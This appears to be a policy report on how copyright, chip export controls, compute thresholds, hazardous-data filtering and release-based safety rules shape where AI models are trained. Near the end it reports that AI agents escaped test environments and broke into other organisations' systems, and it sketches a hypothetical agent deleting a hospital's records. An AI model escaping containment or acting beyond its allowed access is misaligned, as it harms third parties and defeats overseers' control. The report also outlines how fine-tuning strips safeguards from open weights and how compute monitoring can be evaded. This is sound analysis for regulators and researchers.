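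Money explains which companies can build, but is a worse guide to where they build. The Next Web reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, including $218 billion in California. None of the five largest sites is in California, however. China received $12.4 billion in private investment and still produced 30 notable models.

Where AI staff live is also a poor guide to where models are trained. Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, yet neither is a major site for training. The number of these workers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, but companies kept building there. Researchers in Zurich can run a training job in Ohio over the internet, so a laboratory's chips don't need to be near its staff.

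Access to chips does move training across borders. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so some Chinese companies train abroad. Those that train in China have less computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The sites companies have announced for the next few years also follow power and money more closely than copyright rules. Epoch AI's list from May 2025 included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a 3-gigawatt one in South Korea and a 1-gigawatt one in India. Europe 2031 adds Canada and Brazil. Investors seem willing to commit to sites in India, Brazil, Canada and South Korea before those countries have settled their copyright rules on training. They may expect to use the sites mainly to answer customers' questions,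 which would make the rules on training less important. Some of the sites may never be built.

Copyright could still decide between two places that can both supply the power. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt, so New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over 500,000 pirated books, the largest copyright bill an AI developer is known to have paid, is less than 4 per cent of that. A year's delay in connecting the site to the grid could easily cost more than the settlement. But if a jury had awarded the legal maximum for those books, $75 billion, Anthropic would have owed nearly twice the cost of the site. Copyright probably has little influence on the choice of country while developers expect to settle or win, but it would have a great deal if they came to expect damages near the maximum.

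### Warnings about leaving, and documented moves

Rättzén had seen no case of relocation when he wrote in 2024, and two years later there is still no well-documented case of a developer moving its training to another country and giving copyright as the reason.

The British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network argues that legal uncertainty in the UK is likely to make AI companies relocate, but it names none that has. Onward, a centre-right think tank, claims that British law already prompts developers to train in the United States, Japan and Singapore. Its evidence is that none of the best-known language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, was trained in a British data centre, and that London-based Stability AI trains entirely outside the UK.

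OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that trained their models in the United States, so those models are not evidence that anyone left Britain. Onward also gives no example of a leading model trained in Japan or Singapore. In its paper, Onward complains that Britain has the highest industrial electricity prices among developed countries and planning rules that delay data centres, which could also explain why companies train elsewhere.

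Stability AI is the best example for the relocation argument, because it is a British company that trained abroad and benefited from doing so. In *Getty v Stability AI* it argued that there could be no infringement in the UK because the processing had taken place elsewhere. That defence shows that the location was useful once Getty had sued, but not why the company chose it. Nobody has shown that Stability trained in Britain first and then moved, and it may have trained abroad because it could rent enough chips there.

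In 2024, private investment in AI was €101 billion in the United States and €18 billion in Europe. Oscar Guinea, an economist at a Brussels think tank, wrote for CEPA that this gap shows the consequences of restricting data. But the United States already had about 70 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in 2019, two years before the EU's opt-out rule had to be in force. Something else must have caused the gap at first, even if opt-outs have since widened it.

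Governments have made the same assumption in reverse. In another CEPA article, Seth Hays, who runs a consultancy in Taiwan, describes how Japan and Singapore relaxed their laws to encourage investment in AI. A Singaporean minister told legislators that the change would help the country grow its AI sector. Hays quotes what the two reforms were hoped to achieve but gives no evidence that developers moved to either country because of them.

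OpenAI made its warning about copyright barriers in response to a consultation that the US patent office opened in 2019. The company has since faced a series of copyright suits, yet its largest known site is in Abilene, Texas. The warning may still have been sincere, because it described what would happen if American law stood in the way of training, and so far the courts have not said that it does.

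Documented sites in France and Italy, which both have an opt-out, suggest that the rule has not kept all developers away. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a language model about the size of GPT-3, on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The French government provided the computing time, which is enough to explain the choice of site. Mistral, the leading French developer, thanked the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, in the 2023 paper on its first model. It also thanked CoreWeave, a cloud company whose data centres were then all in the United States. In May 2025 Epoch AI listed Mistral as the user of a planned 1-gigawatt campus in France, with about 500,000 chips, due in 2028.

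The EU is trying to attract more training by providing computing power and has left its copyright exception unchanged. According to interface, a European think tank, the EU plans 19 "AI factories", each with the computing power of up to 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the gigafactories' capital cost. At full size, the 19 factories together would have the computing power of 475,000 H100s, about a third of what Colossus 2 has now. If training in Europe remains rare after the EU has built these sites, it will be difficult to blame copyright without first ruling out a shortage of chips.

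None of this evidence covers European companies that were never started, whether because of the opt-out rules or the price of chips. Researchers can survey the people who decided against starting one, but their answers have the same weaknesses as the industry surveys behind the economic forecasts.

### Products kept out of Europe

Developers also respond to strict rules by keeping products out of the market. They have done this several times in the EU, and these cases are much better documented than relocation because customers notice when a product is missing.

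| Product | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT in Italy** | OpenAI blocked it for about a month from the end of March 2023 | Data protection: an order from the Italian regulator |
| **Bard, Google's chatbot** | It reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere | Data protection: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
| **Meta AI, Meta's assistant** | Meta postponed it in June 2024 and released it in the EU in March 2025 | Data protection: a dispute over training on users' posts |
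| **Apple Intelligence on iPhones** | It reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition law: the Digital Markets Act |
| **Llama models that process images** | From September 2024 Meta's licence withheld them from people and companies based in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, chiefly data protection |

None of the companies named copyright as the reason. Apple argued that the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with their own, could force it to weaken the security of its devices. That requirement does not concern how models are trained, so Apple could not have avoided it by training its models elsewhere.

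The data protection cases did concern training. In May 2024 Meta told its European users that it would train AI models on their public posts from 26 June. It relied on "legitimate interest", a ground in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Users could object by filling in a form. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries that Meta should have asked for consent. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June.

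X, Elon Musk's social network, had already started using public posts to train Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. Users had to switch off a setting to opt out. In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X to the High Court in Dublin. Within days X agreed to stop using posts collected from people in the EU between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the regulator ended the case. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the training of Grok.

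These interventions were faster than any copyright case, partly because Meta had announced its plan and the posts came from its own service, so nobody had to prove where the data came from. A regulator could also act before training began, while a copyright owner usually sues years later. The GDPR also covers the activities of a company's European establishment wherever the processing takes place, so Meta could not have avoided the regulation by sending the posts to a data centre in Texas.

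The dispute changed the training data, but there is no sign that it led Meta or X to move any computing. Both companies kept training in the meantime on posts from the rest of the world. A rule on training data had therefore changed what went into a model trained on another continent, which the EU's copyright exception cannot do by itself.

The effect did not last in Meta's case. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, advised that legitimate interest could justify training, depending on the circumstances. It also advised that unlawfully training a model on personal data could make later use of the model unlawful, unless the model contained no personal data. That goes further than the English ruling in *Getty*, in which unlicensed training did not by itself make the weights an infringing copy.

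Meta then announced that it would start training on European posts on 27 May 2025, with a simpler objection form. Four days before that date, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training. The dispute delayed Meta's use of the data by 11 months and left users with much the same opt-out as before.

Meta's licence for Llama does not let companies based in the EU build on the models that process images, but it does let people in the EU use products that others have built with them. A French start-up therefore cannot fine-tune one of these models to read medical scans, while an American competitor can do so and sell the result in France. This hurts the smaller European firms that adapt other companies' models, which are also the firms least able to move abroad.

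## Safety limits on computing power, chips and hazardous data

Chinese companies appear to have moved AI training abroad because of American controls on chips, while no developer is known to have done so because of copyright.

Besides chips, governments regulate the amount of computation that goes into a model, and some researchers want to keep dangerous biological information out of training data. How well each rule works across borders depends on whether a developer can move or copy the input and whether anyone would notice a breach.

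### Counting the operations in a training run

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Developers above these thresholds have extra duties, mostly concerning testing and disclosure around a model's release.

Legislators chose computation partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The estimate depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips achieve, and how long they run.

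Take Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. American export law rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives the H100's rating as about 15,800. Dividing by 16 bits gives about 990 trillion operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of the peak. If a developer runs 30,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

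30,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations

This run is just above the American threshold, and one with 3,000 chips would be just above the European one. But if the 30,000 chips reached only 35 per cent of their peak, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵, below the American threshold. Satellite pictures can help an inspector estimate how many chips are in a building, but not how efficiently they ran or how many days they spent on one model, so regulators depend on the developer's own records.

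A developer cannot avoid the EU's threshold by training a model abroad, because the AI Act covers models on the EU market wherever they were trained. The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers need less computation every year to build an equally capable model.

### Why a fixed threshold covers less each year

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper on how countries could check each other's compliance, uses an older estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. The paper also reports that computing power gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

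A newer estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) derived it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their method treats capability as one number, which they acknowledge is a simplification, since some models are better at code and others at pictures. Google DeepMind funded the work.

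The table shows what it would take to match a 10²⁶ run later on, assuming an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| | Now | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operations, if efficiency rises sixfold a year** | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| **H100 chips needed for 100 days** | 30,000 | 5,000 | 830 |
| **Rental cost** | $144 million | $24 million | $4 million |
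| **Operations, if efficiency rises threefold a year** | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

If rental prices also fell by a factor of 1.3 each year, the cost after two years would be about $2.4 million. A developer could match the original model while staying below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or about 25 months at the threefold rate.

These figures apply to a developer that knows the better methods. Leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so a small company may need longer to catch up than the table suggests. By then the largest developers will have stronger models, but a model that could help someone make a weapon when it was at the frontier will still be able to.

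Anthropic has now shown that the erosion affects the strongest laboratories too. On 4 December its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, made the same point on X and said that people often overestimate the computing power behind its models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

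A rule that starts at 10²⁶ therefore misses most of the year's Claude models. The EU's threshold may still cover them, since "considerably less" than 10²⁶ can be well above 10²⁵. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, which could have exceeded the American threshold.

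In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Under one such plan, countries could safely publish advances in training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, the plan has a gap. Nesov answered that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that a model like Fable 5.0 might still take 10²⁶ operations with the newest methods. His guess is weak evidence because it rests on assumptions about Anthropic's chips and profit margins, but the computation needed for dangerous capabilities is the right quantity to debate.

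Governments could lower their thresholds to keep up. At the sixfold rate, a regulator would have to cut a 10²⁶ threshold to 2.8 × 10²⁴ within two years to keep covering models as capable as those at the threshold today. It would then have to monitor everyone with about 830 chips instead of 30,000, and many of them would be universities and companies building harmless products. In the EU, the Commission can partly address this by designating models below the threshold as systemic risks because of their capabilities.

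Laboratories are discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they adopt common limits based partly on it. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when a developer uses better methods as well as when it uses more chips, so better methods would not weaken these limits as they weaken limits on computing power. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make a much more capable model. Outsiders would also have to trust the laboratory's own measurement, as they do with counts of operations.

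Thresholds count only the computation that goes into a finished model. Researchers also use chips for the experiments that lead to better methods, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chip controls limit these experiments as well as the final training run.

### Chips, which nobody can copy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has widened the controls in stages. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences. The controls are a national security measure meant to slow Chinese development of AI with military uses, but they restrict an input to training.

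Export controls work better on chips than on books or web pages, because developers can copy text but not chips. Only a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, can make the most advanced chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, American controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them by ordering from a Taiwanese factory. The controls still apply when an owner resells a chip in another country.

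Chips can still be smuggled. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore government confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that were sent to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Associated Press). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The headline of *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Such high prices suggest that smuggling supplies far less than Chinese companies want.

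For years, Chinese companies also had a lawful way to use the restricted chips. In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing that could not buy an H100 for its own data centre could still rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

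### Chinese training in South-East Asia

In November 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. If the report is right, a rule on training inputs changed where companies trained their models.

Later estimates of who uses the region's data centres fit the report. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calculates that 32 per cent of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would reach 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, and she notes that without public data the true figure could lie anywhere in a wide range. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York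 Times* count, which found that at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in these countries belonged to companies with part-Chinese ownership or Chinese customers. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies that build, supply or run such centres.

Neither count shows what the chips were used for. ByteDance has many users in the region and needs computers near them, so some of the capacity may be used only to answer requests. Land and electricity also attract data centres of every kind, as they did in Johor.

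Better evidence suggests that the chip controls moved some of the training out of China. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented computing power abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026. Two-thirds of that demand goes to South-East Asia. Companies rarely rent so much foreign capacity if they can build as cheaply at home. China has abundant electricity but lacks the chips. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of the leading Huawei and Cambricon products 55 to 75 per cent below that of the H100, which is no longer Nvidia's best.

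On 12 November 2026, a few days before Washington acted, The Business Times reported in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve chips because they feared limits on remote use. They would have had less reason to hurry if they had come to the region mainly for land or local customers.

The contrast with copyright probably comes from the size of the obstacle. A developer that trains in the United States takes a legal risk it can estimate and pay for, as Anthropic did with its settlement, but a developer without chips cannot train a frontier model at any price. The Chinese companies also went abroad to avoid a United States rule while still needing chips the United States controlled, so it could restrict them there too. A country that regulates only the copying of books has no similar control over a developer that leaves.

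### The American response

The first step was guidance on purchases, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 31 May 2026. Under it, a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even when it buys through a foreign subsidiary. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), traces the requirement to 2023 and explains that confusion arose after the Trump administration abandoned a wider set of rules. Beijing criticised the guidance, though lawyers interviewed for Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) said it was more a clarification than a new restriction. Quartz (2026) linked it to the question of whether Chinese AI companies had been buying chips through Malaysia. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

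In the second step, a rule that took effect on 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to remote access so that nobody could circumvent them "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

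Dividing 12 million by the H100's rating of 15,800 gives about 760 chips. Running all year at 40 per cent of peak, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the EU's threshold for a single model. Chinese customers can therefore still rent enough computing power at one site to train a modest model, but far too little for a frontier one. This limit will also become less effective. Two years from now, at the sixfold rate, 760 chips could match today's 10²⁶-operation run in about 110 days.

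Law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule's provisions against evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as a single data centre, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large Chinese customer between linked buildings. The limit also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later turned over to Chinese customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Recommender systems, the software that chooses which video to show next, are exempt, which may matter to ByteDance.

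The United States now also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence to be granted before it can buy chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one.

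Governments in the region have not resisted much. Malaysia is investigating whether importers sent chips on to other countries, and its trade ministry said it would not let others use the country to get around export controls, Tang reports. Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool* (2026). Before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies abroad to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese.

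Enforcing the limit on rentals will be harder than stopping a shipment. A frontier data centre the size of Colossus 2 is easy to find, but 760 H100s with their cooling need only about one megawatt. Satellite images also don't show who has rented a chip. Data centres must identify their end users, but an operator could hide a Chinese customer by using a reseller. The rule covers such indirect access, but the authorities can enforce it only if they find out about the arrangement.

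The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, which companies can change. A Chinese founder who registers a new parent company in Singapore may fall outside it, at least on paper. This would be a new form of jurisdictional arbitrage, in which a company relocates without moving its training.

The rule may not last in its present form. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks between the two governments before their trade truce ends on 10 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already loosened direct sales in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. If China can import more chips, its companies will need fewer foreign data centres. Congress may tighten controls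 instead. Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access and that some lawmakers want to add further export controls to the annual defence bill.

The November rule also formally repealed a Biden administration control on the export of model weights, which the Trump administration had announced in 2025 it would not enforce. Because weights are a file, the United States could never have tracked copies of them around the world as it tracks chips.

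### Removing dangerous text before training

Data are as easy to copy as weights. Safety researchers worry most about biological data, such as methods for making a virus more transmissible. A model that has learned such methods could help someone with little training cause an epidemic.

Developers usually deal with hazardous knowledge after training, by teaching the model to refuse. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can undo that by fine-tuning the model for a few hours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether removing the knowledge from the training data is safer. The researchers used a quick search for suspicious terms to flag documents, then a trained classifier to select which of those to discard. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and compared their answers to questions used as a proxy for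 dangerous knowledge.

The filtered models did much worse on those questions and about as well as the others on everything else. When the researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps, covering 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner.

These are good results for an attack of that size, and it requires little computation. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations here. One H100 could do that in about nine hours. The attacker is limited by the amount of text, since 300 million tokens is roughly 2,500 books. Someone who could collect more text could train the model further.

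An attacker may not need to retrain the model. In the study, filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or the model found it with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for. The models tested were also far smaller than today's leading ones, which might work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in their training data.

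A legal requirement to filter out hazardous data would be easier to check than a copyright opt-out, because a regulator could test the finished model on dangerous biology without searching the training set. The regulator would be enforcing a rule about inputs by testing outputs, and could do so wherever the developer had trained the model. A high score would not prove that the developer had broken the rule, since the model might have reached the answers by reasoning, but it would show that the rule had failed in its purpose.

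### Restricting access to data

Filtering works only if the developer chooses to do it. Some biosecurity researchers would therefore restrict access to the most hazardous biological data, using levels like those laboratories use for handling pathogens. Vetted scientists could still use the data, perhaps only on secure computers from which they could export results but not the data itself.

A new restriction comes too late for data that scientists have already published, because it does not remove existing copies. The genome of an influenza virus is about 13,500 letters long, no longer than a long newspaper article. Public databases have distributed such genomes for decades, and any country or person may hold a copy. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA that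 it released in 2025. But anyone who downloads the model can get those genomes elsewhere and fine-tune it on them.

The rules could be more effective for data that do not exist yet. Measuring how each mutation changes a virus's ability to spread is expensive, and few laboratories can do it. While only one laboratory holds the measurements, a funder or government can set conditions. But if one country requires secure storage and another lets its laboratories publish, developers everywhere can download the published results, much as they can copy opted-out works in Singapore.

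Developers have less reason to evade a rule on hazardous data than a copyright opt-out. Training on a newspaper's archive makes a chatbot better, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* lost little that an ordinary customer would want when hazardous data was filtered out. Most companies would probably comply without considering a move abroad. The danger comes from the few people who want the hazardous knowledge itself, and they would need only the data, a published model and a rented chip.

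A single breach can also do more harm under a safety rule than under a copyright rule. If one developer ignores a novelist's opt-out, the novelist has a claim worth a few thousand dollars, and other developers' compliance still has value. If one developer trains a capable model on dangerous biology and publishes the weights, people in every country can download it, and compensation would not undo any epidemic that resulted.

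## Safety rules tied to release, and models used only inside a company

Once a hazardous dataset or model is public, no government can withdraw it, and compute thresholds cover less each year. Legislators have therefore tied most safety rules to a model's first release to customers. These rules apply wherever the model was trained, as the AI Act's copyright duty does. Their weak point is the period before release, when the developer's own staff may already be using the model.

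### What the EU requires of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four duties on top of those in Article 53. Providers must test the model, partly by attacking it as a hostile user would; assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level"; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its infrastructure from attackers.

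Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, signatories examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They report their findings to the AI Office when they release the model. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they have five days to tell the Office.

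These duties depend on supply in the EU. The connecting factor, meaning the link that brings a company under a country's law, is the European customer.

### The American bills

The United States has no federal law of this kind yet. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already covers some internal use by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, took a similar approach. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would publish a transparency report by the day they deployed a model. They would also report catastrophic risks from their own use of models, including those deployed only internally, through a confidential channel.

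*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three stronger bills that were before Congress by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation scheme for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Rule | What triggers it | Connecting factor | Who examines the model | Power to stop it |
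|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Placing a model on the EU market | Customers in the EU | The developer, with checks by the AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (House discussion draft) | Deployment, internal or external | The developer's presence in the US for internal use, the American market for release | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
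| **MONITOR Act** (Senate) | Release | The American market | Independent verification organisations | Nobody may release a model without approval |
| **FRONTIER Act** (House, revised) | Being a large developer | The developer's own activities | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models |

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covered companies according to their spending on AI research. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A model used only inside a company can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the bill. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer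 would mostly have to explain how it manages the risk.

A duty to get approval before release can bind a foreign company that wants American customers. Placing evaluators inside a company requires authority over its premises, so the SAFE AI Act could put them in a San Francisco office but not in one in Paris or Hangzhou, unless the company and its government agreed.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the Trump administration already runs something close to approval before release, and the MONITOR Act would make it law. The SI Force, a White House body that deals with advanced AI, has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

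### How far a large market reaches

Developers spread the cost of one training run over all their customers, so giving up a market of 450 million people is expensive. If keeping two versions of a product also costs more than keeping one, the company tends to adopt the strictest large market's rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect.

The effect is stronger for some safety duties than for others. If the EU requires a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, people outside Europe benefit too, because the result is the same everywhere. But a company can switch on a filter that blocks certain answers only for European users.

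A developer can also decline the bargain, as Meta did when it withheld some Llama models from companies based in the EU. Or it can release a model in the United States in March and in Europe in June, so that the rest of the world uses the model for three months before anyone has to answer to the AI Office for it. Small countries have less bargaining power. If Norway alone required a costly test, most developers could do without the Norwegian market.

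None of this helps with a developer that sells nothing in the market concerned, or has not yet started to.

### Where the comparison with copyright fails

The earlier copyright example involved two countries, one where the developer copied the books and one where it sold the chatbot, but a safety example needs a third, where the harm occurs. Suppose a developer in country A finishes training a model in January and plans to offer it in country B in August. From February, its engineers let the model write code and run experiments with access to the company's network. In April, an agent built on the model gets on to the internet and deletes the records of a hospital in country C, where the developer has no customers.

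An author in B loses income mainly after August, when readers in B can buy what the chatbot writes, and B's courts and regulators can act against the seller. The hospital in C loses its records in April, and C's market gives its government no bargaining power over the company. C can apply its computer crime laws, and its courts can hear a claim for damages because the damage happened there, but the company's money, staff and logs are in A. B's release rule does not yet apply, and only A could have required precautions in March.

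In the safety example, A's leniency determines whether the accident happens, whereas in the copyright example it helped the developer and did authors in B very little harm beyond what the outputs did.

The hospital would also find it harder than GEMA to prove what happened. GEMA could show what was in Suno's weights by prompting the public service and comparing the songs, but the hospital cannot prompt an unreleased model. It may see an intruder in its logs without learning that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose it was.

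Training a model abroad may let a developer avoid a copyright rule, but not a release rule. The developer can avoid a release rule by postponing the release. In the meantime, it can earn money by selling software that the model wrote, or use the model to build a better one. A strict release rule with no matching rule for internal use therefore gives a company a reason to keep its strongest model to itself for longer.

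The comparison holds best for misuse by customers. A fraudster needs access to a chatbot to get its help, so a rule at the point of sale applies before the harm occurs, as it does for infringing songs. But the victims may live in another country. For example, a subscriber in B who gets help making a virus can start an epidemic in C.

### The research exemption and the European investigation

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into the systems of other organisations. By the end of July, the European Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Its questions to leading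 providers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

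Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a first test of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

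Both sides can cite the Act's text. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent on the open internet is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the first large training run, and they count later versions built on that run as the same model. If an escaped agent came from the same original training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the company was arguably testing a model it had already placed on the market, and the exemption would not apply. If the agent came from a new run, the company's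 claim to the exemption looks much stronger, at least until it releases that model.

Recital 97 also supports the Commission. It exempts companies from the model duties when they use their own model for purely internal processes that don't affect anyone's rights, but under the recital those duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, as Quintais argued about the copyright rule, so a court is unlikely to base a fine on that sentence alone.

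Even under a favourable reading of all these provisions, the hospital in country C gets no help. Article 55 concerns systemic risks at Union level, which is why the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. If a company never releases the model in Europe, its systemic-risk duties for that model never begin.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it releases the model in every country at once. The EU's AI Act counts a direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, so a developer in Toronto that uploads its weights to a public site probably has to meet the Act's duties from that day. Publishers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

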